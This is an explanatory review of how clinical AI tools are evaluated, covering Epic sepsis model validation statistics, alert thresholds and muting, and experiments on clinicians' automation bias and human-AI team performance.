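*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 encounters at four US health systems between August 2023 and March 2025. The researchers collected scores prospectively, as the model produced them, but the study was not silent because staff were receiving the model's alerts. A culture and antibiotics are part of the definition of sepsis, so an alert that prompted a doctor to order them may have helped make the model's prediction count as correct. The researchers acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's accuracy. Sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals switched to the new model, which suggests that the effect was small.

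To compare the sites, the researchers set each threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUROC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | PPV | Sepsis encounters excluded by the first-hour rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
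| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

The same score means different things at different hospitals. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and Emory would have had many more alerts with Michigan's threshold of 14. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but not the highest PPV, because sepsis was rarer there (1.8% of the encounters analysed) than in Oregon (6.4%).

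The model did better where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department. It began there in 72% of sepsis encounters at Emory and 60% at MetroHealth, but in 39% at Michigan and 44% in Oregon. Dutta and colleagues found the same pattern within one health system when they tested whether each score predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The AUROC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

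The last column of the table concerns missing data. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if the result of a complete blood count, a routine test, is not yet available, because such scores vary too much. The researchers therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no blood count. Counting them as missed lowers sensitivity from 60% to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. Doctors probably recognised some of these patients without help, since they were already very ill on arrival. Still, a hospital should include them when estimating what share of its sepsis cases the model will flag in time. Hospitals with slow blood tests will have more such patients.

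The new model was clearly better than the first Epic sepsis model, which the researchers ran in the background on the same patients. The old model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites, and its PPV at 60% sensitivity ranged from 7% to 14%. But the comparison somewhat favours the new model, because all four sites had tuned it to their own patients beforehand and only its alerts were live. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old model in August 2025, according to Epic, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new one.

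The new model's AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. When the model correctly flagged a patient, its score crossed the alert threshold a median of 1.4 hours before the first such order at Emory and 7.1 hours before it at Michigan. The first model did much worse in the similar test by Kamran and colleagues. The new model's real lead over clinicians could be shorter, though, because a doctor may have worried about a patient for hours before ordering anything.

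Dutta and colleagues found that removing scores that came after orders for cultures or antibiotics did not lower the AUROC under the Sepsis-3 definition, but removing those that came after the first lactate order lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75.

### One score per stay or every score

The AUROCs in the table treat each hospital stay as one case. In a preprint, Tuttle and colleagues compared this approach with one that tests each prediction made during the stay. Their silent test covered 31,951 hospitalizations at the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine, near Boston. The AUROC was 0.86 per hospitalization and 0.62 per prediction.

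An example shows how the same scores can give such different results. Suppose a patient develops sepsis 30 hours after arriving. Her score is above the threshold at hours 2, 3 and 4, during a fever that then settles. It is briefly above the threshold again at hour 20, then stays above it from hour 25 until sepsis begins.

For the per-hospitalization test, Tuttle and colleagues took each sepsis patient's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis. This patient had a high score then, so she counts as one success. For patients who never developed sepsis, they took the highest score of the whole stay.

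A per-prediction test compares each hourly score with what happened in the following eight hours. The high scores at hours 2, 3, 4 and 20 are now false alerts, because sepsis was more than eight hours away. From hour 22 onward, sepsis was at most eight hours away, so the low scores at hours 22 to 24 are misses and the high scores at hours 25 to 29 are true alerts. The same patient, previously counted as one success, now counts as five true alerts, four false alerts and three misses.

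The per-hospitalization method overstates the model's accuracy because researchers choose the eight-hour window after they know when sepsis began, which clinicians on the ward can't do. They also discard the false alerts that the same patients triggered before that window. Patients without sepsis had little time to trigger a false alert, since half left within 4.7 hours. In the study by Kamran and colleagues, patients without sepsis stayed much longer, which may have lowered the model's measured accuracy.

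The details of the per-prediction method also matter. Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged the results, giving more weight to hours with more patients. For example, the AUROC for hour 10 measures whether patients who develop sepsis between hours 10 and 18 have higher scores than the other patients still in hospital at hour 10.

This is a more demanding test than pooling the scores from all hours. Sepsis and high scores were both much more common early in the stay: 72% of cases began within 12 hours, and 13.6% of predictions in the first two hours reached the alert threshold, compared with at most 2.9% later. Because of this pattern, pooling raises the AUROC even if the scores don't distinguish which of the patients on the ward at a given moment is about to become ill. This may be one reason why other studies of the second Epic model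 report higher per-prediction AUROCs.

In the Tufts data, the positive predictive value (PPV) was 14.5% when calculated per hospitalization but 4% when calculated per prediction, or 24 false alerts for every true one. PPV also depends on how soon after an alert sepsis must develop for the alert to count as correct. At the four health systems, staff would have had to evaluate 24 to 69 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within four hours, 21 to 35 for sepsis within 12 hours, and four to eight for sepsis at any later point in the stay.

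The right figure depends on what the alert is for. If the alert calls a nurse to the bedside immediately, the next few hours matter most. If it puts the patient on a watchlist until discharge, counting sepsis that develops two days later is reasonable, and the per-hospitalization PPV is closer to what staff will experience.

### Muting repeated alerts

A patient whose score stays above the threshold could trigger a new alert every 15 minutes. Hospitals therefore often mute further alerts for a fixed period after the first. When the researchers at the four health systems simulated an eight-hour mute, the number of alerts fell substantially, but most of those remaining were still false.

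Muting can also hide an important alert. In the example, the brief rise in the score at hour 20 triggers an alert, which a nurse dismisses after checking the patient and finding nothing wrong. The score rises again at hour 25, but alerts are muted until hour 28, so the next one comes two hours before sepsis instead of five.

Patients who develop sepsis often have early false alerts, so muting is likely to affect the patients the tool is meant to help. This is a particular problem soon after admission, because an alert in the first hour mutes further alerts until the ninth, and most sepsis cases at Tufts began within the first 12 hours. When Tuttle and colleagues applied an eight-hour mute to their data, the per-prediction AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, little better than chance.

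How much harm this does depends on how the nurse responds to the first alert. If the nurse at hour 20 starts checking the patient every hour, muting the later alerts does no harm, even though they count as failures in the statistics. But if the nurse dismisses the first alert, muting the later ones is a real loss. A hospital cannot tell from silent data which response is more common, but it can use the data to test other rules on the same scores, such as a shorter mute or one that ends early if the score climbs well above its level at the first alert.

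### Global and locally tuned versions

Epic built the second model on data from three health systems. A hospital can use this global version unchanged, as Tufts did, or tune it to its own patients. Dutta and colleagues describe the tuning at Mass General Brigham, a system of nine hospitals. Epic fixed the model type, inputs and training settings. The health system matched each input to the equivalent item in its own records, then trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023. The researchers tested the tuned model on patients from March to August 2024 without showing its scores to clinicians.

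| | Version | AUROC per hospitalization | AUROC per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tufts | Global | 0.86 | 0.62 (next 8 hours) |
| Mass General Brigham | Locally tuned | 0.89 | 0.84 (next 8 hours) |
| Four health systems | Locally tuned | 0.82–0.92 | 0.75–0.86 (next 4 hours) |

Tuttle and colleagues expect that tuning would have improved their results, and it probably would have, but the table does not show by how much. The global version did almost as well per hospitalization, and the large gap per prediction may be due as much to the hour-by-hour averaging as to the lack of tuning. The patients and the exact criteria for sepsis also differed. A hospital could measure the benefit of tuning by running both versions silently on the same patients, which none of these three studies did.

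A tuned model can pick up the ordering habits of the local doctors, which inflates its results when it is tested at the same hospital. Tuning also makes results harder to transfer, because each tuned version is in effect a new model. Another hospital cannot infer from the good performance at Emory how its own version will perform or which threshold to use.

### Setting the threshold from the workload

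Researchers often choose the threshold that maximizes Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. This threshold balances sensitivity and specificity, but the index does not factor in how many staff are available. At Mass General Brigham, this threshold was 9, and 21% of all encounters reached it.

A hospital can instead start from the number of alerts its staff can handle. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an early example, a model designed to catch 80% of sepsis cases in an emergency department with no more than 15 false alerts a day. In a test on 93,733 encounters from April 2009 to June 2010, the model caught 76% of cases and wrongly flagged 4.7% of patients without sepsis, or roughly ten false alerts a day.

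Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, used alarm rates to choose a threshold for VC-MAES, a commercial score from 0 to 100 that predicts whether a ward patient will deteriorate in the next six hours. They counted cardiac arrests and unplanned transfers to intensive care as deterioration. Using stored records from 48,790 admissions to a South Korean hospital, they calculated how many alarms each possible threshold would have produced. They aimed for 3 to 10 alarms per 100 patient-days, a range they took from earlier studies. Thresholds from 23 to 39 met this target, and they chose 29.

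| Method | Threshold | Alarms per 100 patient-days | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youden's index | 15 | 19.2 | 78% | 1.2% |
| Alarm budget | 29 | 6.4 | 59% | 2.9% |
| F1 score | 60 | 0.7 | 19% | 13.6% |

Setting the threshold by F1 score, another common statistical method, balances sensitivity against PPV, but here it produced so few alarms that the tool would have missed four out of five events. On a full ward of 30 patients, Youden's threshold would produce about six alarms a day and the budget threshold about two. The budget threshold has lower sensitivity than Youden's, and its warnings come about 36 minutes later on average.

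Six of the twelve authors work for AITRICS, the company behind VC-MAES. Their affiliation matters little for the method, which any hospital can repeat with any score, but it matters more for the claim that VC-MAES beats the simpler NEWS score. When Jang and colleagues compared the two at the same moments in the same patients, VC-MAES caught 52% of events and NEWS caught 23%. But at the thresholds they used, VC-MAES raised more alarms, with 9.7 per 100 patient-days compared with 7.1 for NEWS.

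Jang and colleagues counted at most one alarm per patient per day, however often the score crossed the threshold. A hospital would get that number only if it muted repeat alarms for the rest of the day, which carries risks. But the PPV in the table is based on every scored moment separately, so it is not the share of those daily alarms that were true. A hospital that sets its own limit on alarms should run the tool silently until it has recorded a reasonable number of events, apply the muting rule it intends to use, and count alarms the way its staff would receive them.

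An alert budget keeps the number of alerts manageable, but it does not ensure that the PPV exceeds the risk at which staff would act. At the four health systems, about 3% to 5% of alerts from the second Epic model preceded sepsis within 12 hours. That may justify a quick check by a nurse, but hardly antibiotics for every flagged patient. The researchers there recommend bedside nurse screens or team discussions to separate true alerts from false ones before treatment starts.

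## Experiments that give clinicians wrong advice

To test how clinicians respond to wrong advice, researchers take cases with a known diagnosis, attach advice they know to be right or wrong, and ask clinicians to decide each case. Silent trials cannot show this response. Routine care does not show it clearly either, because errors may be rare and often nobody learns which outputs were wrong.

### Break-even accuracy

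The most informative experiments compare clinicians' decisions with right advice, wrong advice and no advice. Suppose doctors diagnose 85% of cases correctly when the advice is right and 55% when it is wrong. The gap of 30 percentage points shows that the advice influences them, but not how much right advice helps or wrong advice harms. If they diagnose 75% correctly without advice, right advice raises their accuracy by 10 points and wrong advice lowers it by 20.

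Whether such a tool helps overall depends on how often it is right. If it is right in a share q of cases, then:

Accuracy with the tool = q × a1 + (1 − q) × a2

Here a1 is the doctors' accuracy with right advice and a2 is their accuracy with wrong advice. The tool breaks even when the result equals a0, their unaided accuracy. Solving for q gives:

Break-even accuracy = (a0 − a2)/(a1 − a2)

In the example, this is (75 − 55)/(85 − 55), or 67%. A tool that is right 90% of the time would raise the doctors' accuracy from 75% to 82%, and one that is right 60% of the time would lower it to 73%. A tool that is right 70% of the time would still help slightly, even though it is less accurate than the doctors, because they reject some of its errors. If the doctors copied every answer the tool gave, a1 would be 100% and a2 would be zero, and the tool would have to be right more than 75% of the time to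 help.

The formula assumes that the cases the tool gets wrong are no harder for doctors than the rest, and that doctors rely equally on accurate and inaccurate tools. It also treats all errors equally, so a missed cancer counts the same as a needless recall.

### Wrong suggestions on scans

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. A purported AI system suggested a category for each one. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports the results for radiologists at all three levels of experience.

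| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced group gave the wrong category more than half the time. Its members had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to Inside Precision Medicine.

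The radiologists saw a suggestion on every mammogram, so the first column does not show their normal accuracy. The study did not measure their unaided accuracy, which is needed to calculate a break-even point. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 50% of the mammograms correctly without suggestions, the break-even accuracy would be about 50%. If they would have rated 70% correctly, it would be 84%. A wrong category also does not always change a woman's care, since categories 1 and 2 both mean the finding is benign.

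In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 scans of blood vessels in the brain, once with AI marks and once without. On scans where the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in only 7 of 30 with it. The figure fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. With only nine readers in three groups, one unusually cautious or trusting person could change these results considerably.

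A tool can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag an abnormality. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service (NHS) interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cases that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The researchers chose a set of images with many AI errors, so the study shows how readers may respond to a miss but not how often misses occur.

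### Clinical experience

In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 259 primary care physicians and medical students in Sweden 21 photographs of eardrums for 30 seconds each. Without AI advice, the participants diagnosed each ear as having an acute infection, having fluid behind the eardrum or being normal. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with invented AI probabilities that favoured the wrong diagnosis on three of them. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%.

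| Participants | 18 images with right advice: before → after | 3 images with wrong advice: before → after | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 69% → 83% | 35% → 17% | 56% |
| Up to 5 years' experience | 64% → 81% | 40% → 24% | 48% |
| 6–10 years | 67% → 83% | 42% → 27% | 48% |
| 11 years or more | 71% → 87% | 56% → 36% | 56% |
| Everyone | 67% → 83% | 41% → 25% | 50% |

The last column is the loss from wrong advice divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. This is the same calculation as before, except that it allows unaided accuracy to differ between the two sets of images. The three images with wrong advice were much harder to begin with. Using the overall unaided accuracy of 64% in the simple formula would give a break-even accuracy of 67%, because mistakes that people made without the AI would be counted as effects of its advice.

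Hedman and colleagues concluded that the AI misled less experienced participants more often. The most experienced physicians had the highest accuracy with wrong advice, at 36%, but they had started at 56%, and their 20-point drop was the largest of any group. As a share of starting accuracy, they lost about a third, while the students lost half. Experience seems to have helped mainly by giving physicians a higher starting accuracy, though three images are too few to be sure.

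Participants were also seeing the images for the second time, and no group did so without AI, so some may have changed their minds for reasons other than the advice. For a rough idea of how often this happened, when the AI agreed with a correct first diagnosis, participants switched to a wrong one 9% of the time (284 of 3,132). When it contradicted a correct first diagnosis, they switched to a wrong one 54% of the time (174 of 322), so the advice probably caused most of the harmful changes. Under-reliance was also common. When the AI gave the right answer after a wrong first diagnosis, participants still ended up with a wrong one 49% of the time (746 of 1,530).

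Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, report a much larger difference between experience levels. Clinicians reviewed the records of four children, two of them with software that underlined behaviours relevant to autism and suggested a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, trainees got none of the diagnoses right, while clinicians who had completed their training got 67% right. However, there were only 21 clinicians, and the percentages imply that they made about ten decisions with wrong advice, about four of them by trainees. The trained clinicians also did slightly worse when the advice was right (56%), which is hard to explain except by chance. The study gives a reason to test trainees separately in larger experiments, but it is too small to give a usable estimate of how much more vulnerable they are to wrong advice.

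### Biased models and image explanations

Researchers in these experiments choose arbitrarily which cases get wrong advice, whereas a real model may be wrong about the same kind of patient every time. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of such consistent errors on 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read vignettes describing patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

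The first two vignettes had no AI input. The next six came with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The Hospitalist describes a ninth vignette with a consultation instead of AI. Malcom and Smith explain in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that one biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over.

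The researchers also tested a popular safeguard, a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that the model had used. Half of the clinicians saw the heat map with the predictions, and the other half saw only the predictions. If the map highlighted something irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as an elderly patient's low bone density, the clinician could in principle see that the model was relying on age and ignore its prediction.

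| | Predictions only | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Change with the standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Change with a biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Clinicians who saw heat maps still did clearly worse with a biased model than they had done alone, so the maps did not remove the harm. These clinicians did only 2.3 points better with the biased models than clinicians who did not see the maps, and the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2. The maps may therefore have had no effect, or they may have recovered more than half of the lost accuracy.

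Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it means. A bright patch over a bone does not show that the model is using age, so the clinician has to work out why the model might rely on that area and whether the reason is legitimate. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, about two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, so many would not have been looking for signs of it. Sánchez adds that, more generally, explanations that software generates after a prediction only approximate the model's calculation, and different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction.

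By the break-even formula, clinicians using the predictions alone would break even if the model behaved like the standard one for 80% of patients (11.3/14.2). With heat maps, the share is 67% (9.1/13.5), although this figure is uncertain for the same reason as the effect of the maps. If the bias affected 5% of patients, clinicians using the predictions alone would gain about 2.2 points on average, even though they would lose 11 points in the affected group, such as patients over 80.

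Explanations are one of several proposed safeguards, along with nudges, training and accountability. Dratsch told RSNA that automation bias may decrease if users feel accountable for their decisions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tests withholding wrong predictions, again with clinicians who treat acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged three cases alone and then six with AI input. One group saw every prediction, while in place of each wrong one the other group saw a message that the model deferred to them. Withholding the wrong predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased missed diagnoses (false negatives).

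This test was also easier than real use, because the researchers knew which predictions were wrong. A tool in clinical use can withhold only its low-confidence predictions. The biased model in Jabbour's experiment might have assigned high confidence to its pneumonia diagnoses for 80-year-old patients.

### AI training and the argument over automation bias

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which Qazi and colleagues tested whether trained physicians would resist wrong advice from a language model. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. Half received the unmodified recommendations,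 while the other half received recommendations in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six vignettes.

Three physicians graded the reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9% with unmodified advice and 73.3% with the partly wrong advice, a difference of 14.0 points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages cover all six vignettes, only three of which had planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the three without errors, the loss on the other three was about 28 points.

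The physicians could choose whether to consult the advice, so the result did not arise simply because it was forced on them. As Sánchez points out, no untrained physicians took part, so the result does not show that the course was useless. The trial also had no group working without the language model, so it cannot show whether physicians would do better unaided.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that any wrong information has this effect. On this view, a doctor who reads a mistaken referral letter will also reason less well, so a lower score after wrong advice is not evidence that doctors are especially inclined to trust machines. Qazi's trial cannot rule out this explanation, because all the wrong advice came from the same source.

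To test this objection, researchers would have to give doctors identically worded wrong advice, telling some that it came from AI and others that it came from a colleague. They would also need groups that got correct advice and groups that got none. The objection would hold if the wrong advice did equal damage under both labels, but more damage under the AI label would mean that automation has an effect of its own.

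Gaube, Suresh and colleagues had already made the central part of this comparison in *Do as AI say* (2021). They showed 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, which was wrong for two of the X-rays. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half of the participants were told that it came from an AI system and the other half that it came from an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice made both the radiologists and the other physicians much less accurate, and the stated source made no significant difference to their accuracy.

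This result supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, although it does not rule out a small effect of the label. The radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from AI, but they were just as likely to reach the wrong diagnosis. Clinicians' opinions of a tool may therefore be a poor guide to how far they follow it.

Gaube and colleagues also report wide variation between individuals, but their figures for radiologists are close to what chance would produce. Of the radiologists, 28% got both of their wrong-advice cases wrong and 28% got both right. If every radiologist had had a 50% chance of getting each case right, about 25% would have fallen into each group. A hospital could not use a test with two such cases per person to identify the doctors who most need help.

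Presenting identical text under two labels also leaves out some differences between software and a colleague. Gaube and colleagues note that physicians usually ask a colleague after first looking at a case themselves, and can discuss the answer. Software may show its answer before the physician has formed an opinion, and often does not allow discussion. A second experiment could compare the two kinds of advice in their usual form, with conversation allowed.

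Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, counted any response that matched the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, even if the resident would have made the same mistake anyway. In the ear-infection study, participants gave a wrong final diagnosis 585 times when the AI was wrong, but in 411 of those cases they had already been wrong without it. Counting agreement with a wrong tool could therefore exaggerate its influence as much as threefold. A better measure would compare how often people abandon a correct answer after seeing the advice with how often they do so without advice.

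The break-even formula depends only on how accuracy changes, so a hospital can use it to judge whether a tool does more good than harm, whichever side of the dispute is right. The dispute matters more for choosing a remedy. If mistaken colleagues mislead doctors as much as mistaken AI does, a course about AI is unlikely to be enough, and doctors may need more practice in checking any suggestion against the patient.

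### Learning from outcomes

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians lose faith in a bad tool as they see its results. Across two online experiments, 223 physicians each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient recovered. The classification was meaningless, because recovery rates were the same in both groups.

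In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients |
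|---|---|---|
| Drug works: share treated | 89% | 56% |
| Drug works: rating (correct answer 50) | 69.5 | 51 |
| Drug does nothing: share treated | 78% | 37% |
| Drug does nothing: rating (correct answer 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The physicians' own choices limited what they could learn. When the drug had no effect, a typical physician gave it to about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and saw 16 of them recover. The physician could learn that the drug made no difference only by comparing these patients with the seven or so who were untreated, about five of whom recovered. A physician could easily remember the 16 recoveries and credit the drug for them. Physicians who gave the useless drug more often also tended to rate it as more effective.

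The first experiment is weaker evidence of a failure to learn than it appears. A typical physician saw about 27 treated patients with one label and 17 with the other, so the margin of error on the difference between the two groups' recovery rates is about 28 points. A physician who began by believing the label could not have ruled out a real difference of 20 points. The second experiment's result is harder to explain by small samples. The average rating was 68 for a drug with no effect, while the margin of error on the drug's effect was about 40 points for the "highly sensitive" patients.

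Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that some deference was reasonable, because the physicians knew nothing about the disease and nobody had told them that the classification was untested. The experiments also lacked a group with no labels, so they do not show how many physicians would have believed that the useless drug worked anyway. They do not show that AI was the problem either. An earlier version with members of the public produced the same pattern without presenting the classification as the work of AI, which fits the view that wrong information misleads people whatever its source.

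Hospital staff usually get weaker feedback than these physicians did. A doctor who sends a patient home may never hear what happened next, and a patient who recovers after antibiotics might have recovered without them. If physicians struggle to notice a useless classification after 60 immediate, clear outcomes, a hospital should not count on them to notice one during ordinary work.

### From planted errors to patients

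The share of wrong advice was 14% in the ear-infection study, 25% in Gaube's, 30% in the mammography test and half in the physicians' trial in Pakistan. Sánchez notes that the rate in the mammography test was far higher than that of systems in clinical use. The overall drop in accuracy in these experiments is therefore a poor predictor of what a hospital should expect. The drop per wrong answer is more useful, because a hospital can combine it with the error rate of its own tool.

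Even that loss may not carry over to clinical practice. Participants who meet several obvious errors within an hour may start checking more carefully. Clinicians whose tool has been right for months may become complacent, so each of its rare errors may do more harm than in the experiments. A single session can't measure this effect or whether years of use weaken clinicians' own skills.

The effect of wrong advice also depends on which errors researchers choose. In Gaube's study, wrong advice was particularly harmful to accuracy on X-rays where the abnormality was in a place physicians often overlook, such as behind the heart. A real tool can lower clinicians' accuracy much more if it fails on cases they would normally get right, as a model that relies on a shortcut might, than if it fails mostly on cases they also get wrong. Researchers could measure a tool's effect by testing clinicians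 with errors it has actually made instead of invented ones.

Vignettes also remove many of the ways clinicians catch mistakes. On a ward, a doctor who wrongly accepts a diagnosis of pneumonia may see that antibiotics are not working, order another scan or ask a colleague, so the experiments probably overstate the harm to patients. But study participants do not have a full ward of patients waiting, and Rohan Khera and colleagues warn in an editorial quoted by AuntMinnieEurope that time pressure is likely to compound errors from automation bias. Participants also know that no patient will suffer if they are careless, so they may be less thorough than at work.

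*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a design that includes some of what vignettes leave out. Physicians hold a spoken consultation with a simulated patient, decide which questions to ask and request examinations, and the researchers record whether the final diagnosis matches a wrong AI suggestion on the screen. Physicians still cannot get advanced tests in the simulation, and those in the comparison group have no diagnostic aids, not even the reference works that a doctor without AI would normally use.

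## Experiments on how clinicians and AI work together

The planted-error experiments measure how far clinicians follow right and wrong advice. A hospital also needs to know whether a clinician using a tool does better than the tool alone, and researchers often omit this comparison. Strong and colleagues found 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, and 36 of them also reported how the AI did by itself.

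### When a pair can beat the AI

Suppose a doctor diagnoses 75 of 100 patients correctly and an AI tool diagnoses 87 correctly, with this overlap:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 68 | 7 | 75 |
| Doctor wrong | 19 | 6 | 25 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

Together, the doctor and the AI could get 94 patients right, because both are wrong about only six. To do that, the doctor would have to accept the AI's answer for the 19 patients where only the AI is right and overrule it for the seven where only the doctor is right. A doctor who settled these disagreements by tossing a coin would get 81 right on average, more than the doctor alone but fewer than the AI alone.

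More generally:

Correct diagnoses by the pair = 68 + 19a + 7b

Here a is the share of the 19 correct AI answers that the doctor accepts, and b is the share of the seven AI errors that the doctor overrules. The formula assumes that the doctor never abandons a right answer when the AI was also right, and never finds the right answer when both were wrong.

The doctor and AI together do better than the AI alone only if the AI errors the doctor catches outnumber the correct AI answers the doctor rejects. There are only seven errors to catch, so a doctor who rejects seven or more of the 19 correct answers cannot do better than the AI. In the Swedish ear-infection study, when the AI was right, participants who began with a wrong diagnosis still ended with a wrong one about half the time. At that rate, the doctor and AI would get at most 85 patients right, even if the doctor caught all seven errors.

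When the tool is more accurate than the doctor, under-reliance does more harm than over-reliance. If the doctor is more accurate, the tool is wrong in most of their disagreements, so over-reliance is the bigger danger.

### Average results across many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments from many fields, including medicine. To compare tests with different scales, they measured differences with Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. Their *AutoAnalysis* (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set.

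| | 2024 analysis, mostly older AI | 2026 analysis, generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human with AI, compared with human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Human with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People usually do better with AI than without it, but not as well as the better of the two would have done alone. In the 2024 analysis, the pair did better than either alone when the human was the stronger performer, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. In the 2026 analysis, AI help improved people's performance most when the AI was stronger. These results are compatible. The coin-tossing doctor, for example, made 81 correct diagnoses with the AI, compared with 75 for the doctor alone and 87 for the AI alone.

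The second row of the table is less certain than the first. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis included a measurement of the AI alone. The comparison is also slightly biased against the pair, because in a small experiment the better performer may be ahead partly by luck. AI agents searched for papers and extracted the data for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Results also varied so widely between experiments that a hospital cannot use the averages to predict what its own clinicians will do.

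### How radiologists weigh AI probabilities

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied why clinicians fail to gain from an accurate tool. The researchers asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from a set of 324 patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with AI probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both, and estimated the probability of each abnormality. The researchers compared these estimates with the average opinion of five chest specialists who had also seen the history.

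The AI used only the image, yet its AUROC of 0.85 was higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A statistically optimal combination of the radiologists' answers and the AI's would have reached 0.88, so the radiologists' answers contained information that the AI's lacked. Seeing the AI's probabilities moved the radiologists' answers 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

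The AI had no effect on average because its gains and losses cancelled out. It helped when it gave an abnormality a very low probability, and when the radiologist would have been unsure without it. It made radiologists less accurate when it gave a probability in the middle of the range, and when they would otherwise have been confident that nothing was wrong.

To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists update their beliefs:

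Log odds with AI = b × log(strength of AI evidence) + d × log odds without AI

The strength of the evidence is how many times more common the AI's score is in patients with the abnormality than in patients without it. If someone weighed both sources correctly, b and d would both equal 1. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so radiologists gave the AI much less weight than their own judgement. The researchers call this automation neglect. By itself, this neglect would waste information but do no harm, because a radiologist who moves too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the truth.

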